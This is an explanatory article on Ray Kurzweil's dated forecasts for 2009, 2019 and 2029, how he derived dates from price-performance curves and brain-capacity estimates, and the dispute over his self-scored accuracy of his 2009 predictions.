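# Singularitarian futurists' dated predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

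## What did singularitarian futurists predict for 2009, 2019 and 2029?

Singularitarian futurists expect machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence, usually within decades, and expect change after that point to come too fast for anyone to foresee. They call that point the singularity. In the 1990s and 2000s a few of them put years on their forecasts, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most detailed ones. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gives a chapter each to 2009, 2019 and 2029, describing the classrooms, clinics, battlefields and living rooms he expected in those years. His accuracy is disputed. The publisher of his later book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) credits him with dozens of correct long-range predictions, while IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) argues that many of his predictions look weak on close inspection.

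### Singularity and singularitarian

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined (division by zero is the usual example), and from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil uses it as a metaphor. He expects a shift so radical that people of present-day intelligence couldn't comprehend it, though he doesn't expect the rate of change to become infinite. He thinks those who live through the shift will improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

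The metaphor refers to a fairly specific event. Computing gets cheaper, biologists understand the body better, and engineers learn to build at ever smaller scales, until people can extend their brains with layers of simulated neurons running on remote computers. They merge with artificial intelligence and gain millions of times the computing power they were born with. Kurzweil dates this to around 2045, so none of the three years in the 1999 book is the year of the singularity in his sense, and the book's glossary doesn't include the word. He expects machines to reach the human level by 2029. Other authors use "singularity" for the moment when machines become more intelligent than people, whether or not anyone merges with them, and by that definition it could come much earlier.

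A singularitarian is someone who expects a singularity, usually within decades, and often works to bring it about or shape it. Kurzweil accepts the label, and titled a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, gave years for their predictions.

### AGI and the Turing test

Discussions of the 2029 forecasts often involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, rather than a single job. As Kurzweil pointed out, computers in 1999 could already beat people at chess and diagnose certain illnesses, but they couldn't describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table or summarize a film. There is no generally agreed definition of AGI. Two people who agree about the technology will predict different dates if one means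 a machine that matches a typical adult and the other means one that matches the best expert in every field, so a forecast of AGI should include a definition.

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 to get around the problem of defining intelligence. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. If the judge can't tell them apart, the computer counts as having human-level intelligence. Kurzweil notes in his glossary that Turing left important details open, including how long the interview lasts and how sophisticated the judge is.

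Those details can decide the result, as Kurzweil illustrates. Each of his dated chapters ends with a conversation between himself, still in 1999, and Molly, an invented reader who lives in the year the chapter describes. In 2019, Molly has just judged a Turing test. She couldn't tell the computer from the human until about twenty minutes in, when the computer talked about being angry with its daughter and didn't sound sympathetic enough. A few less sophisticated judges couldn't tell them apart. The computer might well have passed if the test had been limited to ten minutes or if Molly hadn't been a judge.

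### Kurzweil's four books

Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. He was writing programs in the 1960s, and his companies later made reading machines for the blind, music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. He holds the US National Medal of Technology, and in 2024 he was a principal researcher at Google. His background shows in the 2009 chapter, which gives the most practical detail on machines that read print aloud, dictation software and electronic instruments, the kinds of products his companies made. The chapter covers bioengineering in much less detail, and he concedes there that the book touches on the subject only tangentially.

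Kurzweil has set out his view of machine intelligence in four main books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* appeared in 1990, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains the chapters of dated predictions. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) turns from machines that rival people to people who merge with machines. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept 2045 as his date for the singularity and wrote that events were on schedule. He bases the dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

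### How the 1999 chapters state their forecasts

Kurzweil's first dated chapter begins "It is now 2009," and he writes in the present tense from there on. He sorts his predictions under ten headings: the computer itself, education, disabilities, communication, business, politics, the arts, warfare, health and philosophy. The 2019 chapter has the same ten headings, while the 2029 chapter has none for warfare. A further chapter extends the predictions to 2099.

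Kurzweil gives no probabilities for his predictions, so a reader can't tell which ones he was nearly certain of and which he thought merely likely. He evidently had some threshold for including a prediction, but he doesn't say how sure he had to be. When Molly reports from 2009 that new drugs have ended most cancers as major killers, he answers that he hadn't been willing to predict this because so many promising treatments had come to nothing. He calls the predictions he did make fairly conservative.

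The predictions also contain few numbers. Most quantities are given in words such as "routinely", "commonly", "emerging" or "growing". A translating telephone could count as in common use when one caller in twenty has tried it, or only when half of callers rely on it, and the chapter gives no threshold. Some forecasts are that something will not have happened yet. In the 2009 chapter, computers still fail the Turing test, machines built atom by atom are not yet practical, and household robots exist but are not fully accepted. A fair grader has to count these as real predictions, although it's usually safer to predict that a hard thing will remain undone.

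The wording also differs between the book's chapters and the time line at the back, which has a shorter list for each year. In the 2009 chapter, bioengineered treatments have reduced the toll from cancer and heart disease; in the time line they have "greatly reduced the mortality" from these diseases. For 2019 the chapter's claim is stronger, with automated driving systems in nearly all roads, compared with most roads in the time line. The reviewer in Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* uses the 2009 time line because Kurzweil himself chose those items for the summary, and thinks many of the predictions in the main text are more ambitious.

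Molly mentions an engineered flu virus that kills sixteen thousand people in 2013, and an edible paste of tiny computers that lets parents track their children. It isn't clear whether these are forecasts or just fictional detail. She also sometimes contradicts the chapters. In 2009, for example, she complains that the translating telephones constantly make mistakes.

### 2009

The samples below, like those for the later years, run roughly from the measurable to the vague.

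- A $1,000 personal computer, in 1999 dollars, performs about a trillion calculations per second.
- A company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon line has passed a trillion dollars in market value.
- People typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a small network.
- Most text comes from dictation software, though keyboards still exist.
- Drivers on long journeys use intelligent roads, where the car locks onto sensors in the highway and steers itself.
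- Translating telephones, which let an English speaker and a Japanese speaker each hear their own language, are in common use for many language pairs.
- Unmanned intelligent aircraft dominate warfare, many of them the size of small birds or smaller.
- A neo-Luddite movement, hostile to new technology, is growing.

The prediction of a trillion-dollar company is very easy to check because it gives a threshold, a year and a region. (The description fits Microsoft, though Kurzweil doesn't name a company.) The prediction of a growing neo-Luddite movement is very hard to check, since some group of that kind is nearly always growing somewhere. Most of the chapter's predictions fall between these two. The one about aircraft, for example, makes at least two claims, one about who or what does the fighting and another about size, and a grader could accept the first and reject the second.

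### 2019

- A $4,000 computing device, in 1999 dollars, roughly equals the human brain in computing capacity, which Kurzweil puts at 20 million billion calculations per second.
- Expected life span has risen to over one hundred years.
- People rarely use paper books or documents.
- People routinely wear three-dimensional displays in their glasses or contact lenses, which project images straight onto the retina.
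- Household robots that clean and do other chores are ubiquitous and reliable.
- Nearly all roads have automated driving systems, and there are very few transport accidents.
- People are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers.
- There is an undercurrent of concern about the influence of machine intelligence.

Many of the 2019 predictions extend those for 2009. Self-driving systems spread from long-distance highways to almost every road, dictation software becomes two-way conversation with a computerized assistant, and book-sized screens shrink into lenses. Blind people's navigation devices, new in the 2009 chapter, are "now perfected". The later predictions therefore depend on the earlier ones. If a technology had not taken hold by 2009, a 2019 forecast that assumed ten more years of refinement was already less likely to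 come true, and the same holds for 2029.

### 2029

- A $1,000 unit of computing has the capacity of about 1,000 human brains.
- The human population has levelled off at around 12 billion.
- Human life expectancy is around 120 years.
- Almost no one works in production, agriculture or transport.
- Engineers have perfected direct, high-bandwidth connections to the human brain, and implants that improve memory and reasoning are becoming available.
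- Computers have read all available literature and multimedia material, and they create significant new knowledge with little or no human help.
- Many of the leading artists are machines.
- Machines claim to be conscious, and people largely accept the claim.

This chapter focuses less on people's possessions and more on the nature of machines. Kurzweil expects growing discussion of legal rights for machines, and Molly sits on a commission trying to decide which of them a census should count as persons. Several of these forecasts depend as much on what people come to believe as on what engineers build, since a computer could have every ability the chapter describes without most people accepting that it was conscious.

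The predictions for all three years include the Turing test. In 2009, computers were predicted to fail it, with growing confidence that they would pass within another decade or two. The prediction for 2019 was widespread reports of computers passing, though none to the standards of knowledgeable observers. By 2029, computers would "routinely pass apparently valid forms" of the test, while people still argued about whether machine intelligence equalled human intelligence in all its diversity. Because the forecast includes this disagreement, continuing debate counts in its favour, and a critic has to show that computers aren't routinely passing or that the tests were too easy.

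The price of computing is the other forecast that appears in every chapter, each time with a number. The book gives two prices for a machine that equals one brain in 2019, $4,000 in the chapter and $1,000 in the table of contents and the time line. The chapter's price fits the neighbouring years better. It implies that the computing speed $1,000 buys grows about 5,000-fold between 2009 and 2019 and about 4,000-fold in the next decade. The lower price implies 20,000-fold growth in the first decade and only 1,000-fold in the second, a strange pattern for an author whose central claim is that progress speeds up.

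## How did Kurzweil turn exponential curves into dates?

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, traces his interest in forecasting to a commercial problem. He thinks most inventions fail because they reach the market before the parts they depend on are ready, or after the opportunity has passed. So around 1980 he began gathering data to help him design products for the world as it would be when he finished them. His most important graph shows how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. He derives dates from it in four steps.

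1. Plot the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, after inflation, for machines from across the twentieth century.
2. Fit a curve to the points and extend it into the future. The curve is steeper than an exponential, so the doubling time gets shorter.
3. Estimate how many calculations per second a human brain performs.
4. Read off the year in which the extended curve reaches that number.

### The law of accelerating returns

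Kurzweil has a theory of why the curve should continue, which he needs because a smooth past is a weak reason to extend a curve by thirty years. The 1999 version of this theory, the law of accelerating returns, covers anything that evolves. Living things and technologies both keep their successful designs and use them to produce the next ones, so the gaps between important events get shorter. Kurzweil says this process accumulates "order", by which he means information that fits a purpose, so a phone book of twice the size contains more information but no more order.

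In this form the law can't produce a date, because order has no unit. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, however, Kurzweil (2001) estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Doubling every decade gives closer to 15,000 years, but he expects the doubling to speed up too. This estimate seems hard to check, because progress has no unit either.

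Computing is easier to measure, and for computing the law has a mathematical version. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, has two main variables: V, the computing speed that a unit of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and better computers help engineers learn faster:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

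Together these make knowledge, and therefore speed, grow exponentially. The second step adds money. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t), and the rate of learning depends on spending as well as speed, then dW/dt = c₂NV and the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

This is an exponential inside an exponential, or a double exponential. Under ordinary exponential growth the doubling time stays fixed, whereas here it keeps shrinking. (The algebra printed in the 2001 essay actually comes out as something slower, with an exponent that grows as the square of time. The slip doesn't affect the essay's dates, which come from a formula fitted to data.)

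The model's weak point is its assumption that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge. If each advance is instead harder than the last, requiring computing in proportion to what engineers already know, W grows as a plain exponential, at the same rate as spending, rather than as a double exponential. Under other assumptions, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite time. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* works through such equations but sets them aside because matter and energy seem to be finite and because the historical trend looks like a double exponential. The theory alone doesn't settle the shape of the curve, so a lot depends on the data.

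### Forty-nine machines

The data cover 49 calculators and computers dated from 1900 to 1998. Five are mechanical, three use relays, eleven use vacuum tubes, twelve use separate transistors and eighteen use integrated circuits. For each one, Kurzweil converts the time needed for one addition into additions per second, then divides by the price in 1998 dollars. The last machine, a Pentium II computer costing $1,500, provides 133 million calculations per second per $1,000.

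The curve in the 1999 book is a fourth-order polynomial, a flexible shape that can bend several times. On a graph where each step up the side multiplies speed by ten, exponential growth makes a straight line, and the fitted curve came out nearly straight with a slight upward bend. Kurzweil reads that bend as acceleration: price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. His 2001 essay replaces the polynomial with a double exponential:

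calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula is about four years in 1900, a little over two years in 1950, fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

The essay's figures from 2000 onwards also switch from the ordinary processor calculations used in the twentieth-century part of the graph to the simple operations of a neural network, which Kurzweil takes to be at least 100 times cheaper. He says this is worth about six years, so the dates would be roughly that much later if the essay had kept counting ordinary calculations.

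### The capacity of the brain

Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 2 × 10^16, or 20 million billion, calculations per second, which he describes as conservatively high. With this estimate, the 2001 formula gives 2023 as the year in which $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain.

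By 2005 he had lowered his estimate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* uses about 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and about 10^19 for one that reproduces the details of every neuron and connection. The 10^16 figure still gives 2023, because halving the requirement moves the crossing point by less than a year. The 10^19 figure is a thousand times higher, but it moves the crossing point only to about 2031.

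These estimates treat one event at a connection between neurons as comparable to one computer operation. They could be far too low, because a neuron may do a good deal of work that the estimates leave out, or far too high, because a well-designed program may do the brain's job in far fewer steps.

The crossing point is a date for hardware only. Kurzweil calls sufficient capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, and he put human-level machines at 2029, a decade after the book's date for the hardware, a gap that does not come from the price-performance curve.

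### A worked example

The chapters imply that the computing power $1,000 buys rises 5,000-fold between 2009 and 2019, from 10^12 calculations per second to 5 × 10^15, a quarter of what $4,000 buys in 2019. That is about 12.3 doublings in 120 months, or one roughly every ten months.

This pace is fast even by the standards of Kurzweil's own table. Price-performance also improved about 5,000-fold between the Apple II of 1977 and the Pentium II of 1998, but that took 21 years.

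If the brain estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the date slips by about 2.7 years, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings at ten months each. Kurzweil writes that even order-of-magnitude errors move the prediction by relatively few years. He told an audience that a factor of a billion would delay it by only a quarter of a century, which is right if the doubling time is ten months.

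An error in the doubling time has a much larger effect, because it applies to all 12.3 doublings. The table keeps the 2009 starting point and varies only the doubling time. The slower rates are hypothetical.

| Doubling time | Years for a 5,000-fold rise | $4,000 buys one brain in | Delay if the brain needs ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | 10 | 2019 | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 12.3 | 2021 | 3.3 years |
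| 18 months | 18.4 | 2027 | 5.0 years |
| 2 years | 24.6 | 2034 | 6.6 years |
| 2.5 years | 30.7 | 2040 | 8.3 years |

With a doubling time of 2.5 years, the progress forecast for ten years takes about thirty-one years. The last column also shows that errors in the brain estimate matter little only if growth is fast. If growth is slow, a tenfold error shifts the predicted date by most of a decade.

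The book's dates are also somewhat earlier than the 2001 formula implies. The formula gives a $4,000 machine about a ninth of a brain's capacity in 2019 and a whole brain's in 2022. For 2029, it gives $1,000 of computing the capacity of about 60 brains, while the chapter predicts 1,000, which the formula reaches in 2032. This sixteenfold difference amounts to only three years, but a grader who checks whether a prediction came true by its stated year would mark one that was three years late as false.

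### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil himself raises an obvious objection, that exponential growth always stops. His example is rabbits that reach Australia, multiply for a while and then run into predators or a shortage of food. He accepts that any particular technology behaves this way. Its progress follows an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then flat as the method approaches its limits.

In 1999, Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to end by 2020, when the insulating layers in a transistor would be only a few atoms thick. But integrated circuits were the fifth technology on his graph, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors, and growth had continued through all four changes. When a method stops improving, engineers and investors have more reason to develop a replacement,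 which then starts its own S-curve. Kurzweil thinks the steep parts of these curves form one long exponential. He expected the sixth technology to be chips built in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes, with optical, DNA and quantum computing as other candidates.

A rabbit population stops growing exponentially when it runs out of resources, so Kurzweil also has to explain why computing won't. In 1999 he argued that technology needs only its own accumulated order and a disorderly environment to draw new options from, and that both are unlimited. By 2010 he was arguing more concretely that storing or processing a bit of information takes almost no matter or energy. He does accept that physics sets a limit, but he places it too far off to affect his predictions for 2029. In 2001 he wrote that computing wouldn't approach the limit in the 21st century, and in 2010 he expected computing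 to reach it late in the century.

### Problems with the curve fit

The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on a few old machines, because points at the ends of a series affect a fitted curve most. The first point on the graph is the Analytical Engine, which the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never completed. Kurzweil dates it to 1900, his estimate of when its mechanical technology became feasible.

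Leaving out Babbage's engine doesn't solve the problem. If one starts with the next machine, a tabulator of 1908, and divides the table at the Colossus, a British codebreaking computer of 1943, price-performance doubles every 2.3 years before it and every 2.2 years after, which is almost no acceleration. If one divides the table at the American ENIAC, three years later, the doubling time falls from 3.0 years to 1.9, which looks like strong acceleration. Price-performance doubles yearly only in the last three machines, from 1993, 1996 and 1998, and the fitted formula of 2001 is already about six times above the 1998 machine.

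Some of the measured improvement also comes from a shift in the kind of machine chosen. Most of those from the 1950s and 1960s are expensive installations for governments and large companies, and every one after 1980 is a personal computer. A small DEC PDP-8 offered 36 times as much computing per dollar as a large IBM 360 in the mid-1960s, when both were on sale.

Another objection is that the graph doesn't show what caused the improvement. Chip engineers at the end of the 1990s knew the cause, and they had specific reasons to expect a slowdown. For decades they had relied on Dennard scaling. When they made a transistor smaller, they could lower its voltage and current in proportion, so a given area of chip used the same power even though it held more transistors and ran faster. Many of them expected that this would soon end, and that transistors would keep shrinking without the usual increases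 in speed.

They also had a more mundane explanation for the recent acceleration. The industry published a roadmap based on Moore's law, and companies competed to beat it, which for a few years made progress look faster than exponential. Few engineers thought that could last. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil mentions a similar idea from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who saw Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil preferred a deeper explanation based on the nature of evolution. If Isaac was right, the trend could weaken whenever companies found the goals too expensive to meet.

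Kurzweil replies that such objections concern a single technology, while the trends "outrun the specific paradigms they are based on". By the 1950s, engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper, and someone who understood tubes perfectly might have predicted stagnation just before transistors took over. Kurzweil's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the end of Dennard scaling means the end of progress in computing.

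It is a much weaker defence of the dates. A forecast for 2019 can come true only if the next technology arrives on time and improves at least as fast as the last one. The 1999 book does expect it to take over "without missing a beat", but the table contains at least one long pause. After the Colossus in 1943, no machine offered much more than three times its computing per dollar until 1960. (The Colossus did one specialized job, so its figure may be too high.) Kurzweil's theory allows for such a gap, since growth eventually resumed, but his ten-month doubling time does not. A forecaster in 1943 who had counted on a steady doubling would have been badly wrong about the 1950s.

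### Dates without a curve

Most of the predictions in the 1999 chapters aren't about calculations per second, so Kurzweil couldn't read them off this graph. Some rest on trends he described as exponential without fitting a curve. In 2001 he wrote that the human life span was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a full year. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. If he had plotted it from 1950, as he did with computers, he would have seen a roughly straight line that was starting to flatten.

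Kurzweil took other dates from prototypes. He says he based his predictions on technologies and trends he "could touch and feel". For example, a translating telephone needs software that recognizes continuous speech from any speaker, software that translates text, and a synthetic voice. In 1998 he judged that all of these already ran on personal computers, and the company that had bought his speech-recognition business was preparing a demonstration. He expected a commercial system early in the next decade.

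His reasoning about self-driving cars was similar. Engineers had tested them on Interstate 15 in southern California in 1997. Sensors for an existing highway cost about $10,000 a mile, compared with $1 million to $10 million for a mile of new highway, and a national consortium was predicting automated highways in the first decade of the new century. Cheaper computing helps with both products, but it doesn't determine when a highway authority will install the sensors or how many mistakes people will tolerate from a translating telephone.

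## How did Kurzweil score his 2009 predictions at 86 per cent?

Kurzweil graded the predictions himself, twice in 2010. In January, the futurist blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the 2009 predictions that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the 1999 book had made 108 predictions for 2009, and that 102 of them were correct or soon would be. IEEE Spectrum printed his totals and calculated the score as 94.4 per cent. In his full analysis, the essay dated October 2010, Kurzweil counts 147 predictions and rates 127 of them, or 86 per cent, as correct or soon to be correct.

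| Kurzweil's verdict | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| About ten years off | 2 | (not used) |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but was about to. He gave different limits for how soon it had to come true. In January he allowed "just a few years", and in the essay "the next year or couple of years". In 2012 he said it meant 2010 or 2011.

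Kurzweil doesn't say in the essay's overview why the total rose from 108 to 147, and readers can't match the two counts item by item without a list of the original 108. He had probably begun to split the text into smaller predictions. In the essay, he divides a short passage about telephones into four predictions, that phones translate, that a personal computer serves as the phone, that calls are mostly wireless, and that calls include moving pictures. He divides a sentence about what people store on their home servers into two, one for documents, music and films and another for virtual reality environments. He also became stricter. The number of outright failures stayed at three (counting the two that were ten years off as failures), but 14 of the 39 extra verdicts are only "partially correct", and these account for the whole drop from 94 to 86 per cent.

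Splitting the text into smaller predictions also gives more weight to subjects the book covers in detail. Nine of the "correct" verdicts under education and disabilities concern software and pocket devices that read print aloud, and for all nine his main evidence is a product or study from a company he founded. In 2008 his company did bring out a reading machine that fitted in a blind person's palm, but this was largely one success counted nine times. By contrast, a five-sentence forecast of ubiquitous voice interfaces with animated characters counts as a single prediction, which he marked partially correct.

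Kurzweil judged some claims twice and gave them different verdicts. He predicted that people would create most text by dictation, and marked this partially correct under computers but wrong under education. He marked translating telephones as essentially correct under communication. Under disabilities, he marked as correct a prediction that hearing people would commonly use machines that translate speech as they listen.

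### How he reached the verdicts

Many of the verdicts are easy to accept. Telephone calls had become mostly wireless, shops sold music as files with no physical object, and nearly a fifth of American students in higher education were taking an online course by 2006. Predictions that contain words like "computer", "common" and "routinely" are harder to judge.

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" such as rings and earrings, and he marked this correct. He pointed out that portable computers in the 1990s were heavy and carried under one arm, whereas by 2010 people had them in shirt pockets and on belts, and wore small music players as pins. He also cited hearing aids, a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole, and a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. The shoe is a good example of an embedded computer, though not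 a common one. The jacket carries gadgets in its pockets but has no computer built into it.

**Portable computers without keyboards.** He marked this correct too, counting music players, cameras, phones and game players as portable computers. He added, correctly, that every laptop had a keyboard when he made the prediction, but this compares the laptops of the 1990s with all the portable devices of 2010. Handheld games and digital cameras had no keyboards in 1999 either, so if they count as computers, it's not clear that much had changed. His better argument is that the original passage describes devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, which fits a smartphone much better than a camera.

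Kurzweil judged his prediction of a dozen networked computers on and around the body essentially correct. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player and a wireless headset in their pockets, and a notebook computer and printer in front of them. He argued that each device might contain more than one computer, bringing the total "close to a dozen", and that chips with several processing cores would soon push it higher. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, was willing to count anything with a microprocessor but still doubted that many people carried a dozen. He also asked how many of the devices were networked with each other, beyond a phone and its earpiece.

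To support his prediction of translating telephones, Kurzweil cited Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated speech between Spanish and English. It came out in October 2009, just before the deadline, and versions for Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic followed in 2010. He argued that he had predicted the technology would be "commonly used", not ubiquitous, and said that Jibbigo became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. That launch shows demand for one app in 2010, which is weak evidence that people were commonly using such telephones "for many language pairs" a year earlier.

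Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would have the capacity of a human brain by 2009, which he estimated at 20 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). He marked the prediction "essentially correct" because IBM was building a machine of that speed, Sequoia, which was due to start work in 2012. The prediction wouldn't qualify under his later definition of "essentially correct", which required it to come true in 2010 or 2011.

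In January Kurzweil told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors were already 3-D chips. Rennie replied that they were a niche product, and cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest by 2015. In the October essay Kurzweil still marked the prediction correct, but narrowed the claim to image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. He also quoted a forecast of 6 per cent by 2015 for one newer kind of 3-D chip as a sign of progress.

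Critics mostly left the disability predictions alone, but Kurzweil's verdict on one of them is among his most generous. The book predicted that computer-controlled "walking machines", worn on the body, would let paraplegic people walk and climb stairs. Kurzweil marked this correct, but his first example was the iBot, a stair-climbing wheelchair rather than a device worn on the body. He also mentioned a Japanese robotic suit and an American exoskeleton, which were much closer to his prediction, although the American company did not unveil its device until October 2010.

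Rennie's general complaint was that Kurzweil switched between literal and loose readings of his predictions. When Anissimov questioned the prediction that people would use glasses that project images into the eye, Kurzweil answered that he had said only that such glasses would exist and be in use, not that they would be common. He was right about the exact wording. But he also accused his critics of "myopic interpretations" when they read "personal computer" literally. Either kind of reading is defensible if a grader applies it consistently, but choosing between them case by case, with the outcome already known, will nearly always raise the score.

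Kurzweil objected to the article, starting with its use of the word "foolproof". The magazine's editors then admitted that they had inserted the word by mistake after Rennie checked the text.

### Three defences

Kurzweil defends his timing by saying that he specified his predictions by decade, so a product that arrived in 2011 would be roughly on schedule. This seems a fair way to read a book whose chapters are set ten years apart, although two or three years is a long time at the pace he expected of computing. The defence affects only the 12 predictions he called essentially correct, and counting all 12 as wrong would still leave his score at 78 per cent. Most of his disagreement with the critics is about what the words mean in the 115 predictions he called entirely correct.

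He also argues that a critic who expected something to take centuries, or never to happen, can't claim victory just because it came a few years late. His example is from a film he was making, *The Singularity is Near: A True Story About the Future*. He has a real bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the film, an artificial character called Ramona fails the test that year, so Kapor wins, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would be entitled to the money, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct. He takes Kapor to be implying that the prediction is wrong by centuries, if a computer ever passes at all.

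A forecaster who is four years late has understood the world better than one who said "never", but a comparison between two people can't produce a percentage. It also requires knowing what the other person predicted, and Kurzweil inferred Kapor's view. His claims about what others expected of the 2009 predictions are sometimes doubtful. In 2012 he wrote that people in the late 1990s had thought driverless cars were centuries away, but the highway consortium whose work he had relied on had made much the same forecast as he did, and both were wrong.

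Kurzweil had a similar argument with Newsweek. Lyons (2009), in *I, Robot*, a profile of Kurzweil for the magazine, called many of his predictions "wildly, laughably wrong", citing the trillion-dollar company, the unbroken economic boom, the self-driving cars and the 20-petaflop supercomputer. Lyons also made light of his early forecast of the internet, asking who hadn't expected it to catch on. Kurzweil replied in a letter to the editor that almost no one had expected it to, and that people always call his predictions obvious once they have come true. Rennie later offered some evidence for Lyons's side, noting that by 1987, three years before Kurzweil's first book, the French were using almost three million terminals of Minitel, a state-sponsored network, to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

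Kurzweil's remaining defence is that critics select the failures. A sidebar in Newsweek listed three of his 2009 predictions as accurate and a larger number as false. He complained in a letter, much of which he reused in the 2010 essay, that it left out nearly all the successes. He is right about the arithmetic. Anissimov's seven apparent failures are very little evidence of the success rate of the other hundred or so predictions. If they were the only failures among 108 predictions, Kurzweil would have scored about 94 per cent, almost exactly what he claimed.

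Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because some people graded a long list and still disagreed with him. In December 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, himself a singularitarian, reposted a list of about thirty of the 2009 predictions that a member of a life-extension forum had compiled. The list included successes, such as portable computers and wireless telephones, as well as failures. Readers of Yudkowsky's *Disappointment in the Future* (2008) posted their own scores. One counted 9 of 31 as right on a generous interpretation and 2 of 31 on a stricter one. Another thought about one in six had come true, and a third said that most had. These scores aren't directly comparable with Kurzweil's, because the predictions still had a year to go. But the readers were grading the same predictions at about the same time, and one of them got two very different scores just by reading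 them more strictly.

Yudkowsky objected to the "burdensome details" and wasn't arguing that technology moves slowly. Each added detail gives a forecast another way to fail, so "computers will get smaller" is more likely to be true than "computers will get smaller and people will commonly wear them as rings and earrings". The longer version sounds more convincing because it's easier to picture. Yudkowsky thought futurists had little reason to care, since audiences buy visions of the future as entertainment and seldom go back to check them. One reader concluded that Kurzweil should have stated the trends and left out the products. That might have improved his score, but it would have made the predictions much less useful to an inventor planning a product.

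### Forbes, 2012

The argument resumed in March 2012, when Alex Knapp examined twelve of the predictions in Forbes under a headline calling them mostly inaccurate. He was hardest on the forecast that computing would bring continued economic expansion, which he marked "wrong in every way". According to The New Atlantis, Knapp argued that the dot-com bubble burst soon afterwards, a decade of stagnation followed, and better computing arguably made possible the financial instruments behind the 2008 crash.

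Forbes published Kurzweil's reply in full, and 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reprinted much of it. He said the headline was inaccurate, repeated the totals from his essay, and defended several of the twelve predictions. Knapp had called the dictation forecast "not even close". Kurzweil answered that people were commonly dictating text messages and emails to their phones, and that even a spoken question to Apple's assistant Siri created text. But the book had predicted that most text would come from speech, and examples of dictation don't show that. Kurzweil said he had rated his speech recognition prediction partially correct, and didn't mention the second version of it, which he had marked wrong.

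Knapp and Kurzweil had a similar exchange over medicine. Knapp had denied that bioengineered treatments had reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease, taking bioengineering to mean gene therapy. Kurzweil was right that this definition was too narrow. His main counterexample was a stem-cell therapy that he said could repair hearts damaged by heart attacks, but such treatments were still experimental in 2012. Even a proven therapy would not have shown that deaths had fallen, which was what he had predicted.

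Kurzweil was stricter about self-driving cars, rating his prediction wrong because the technology was experimental. Google's cars had by then covered more than 200,000 miles on Californian roads, and four driverless vans had completed a 13,000-kilometre test drive from Italy to China. If he had applied that standard throughout, several of his "correct" verdicts would have been in doubt. For example, he marked as correct the prediction that computers would routinely be able to recognize their owners' faces, though he conceded in the same entry that such systems were not yet widely used.

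### How the figure spread

In his reply to Knapp, Kurzweil referred readers to "a detailed and carefully researched 148 page report" on his predictions. The New Atlantis complained that he hadn't mentioned writing it himself. The complaint is slightly unfair, since he calls it "my report" later in the reply, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraphs could easily have taken it for an outside audit.

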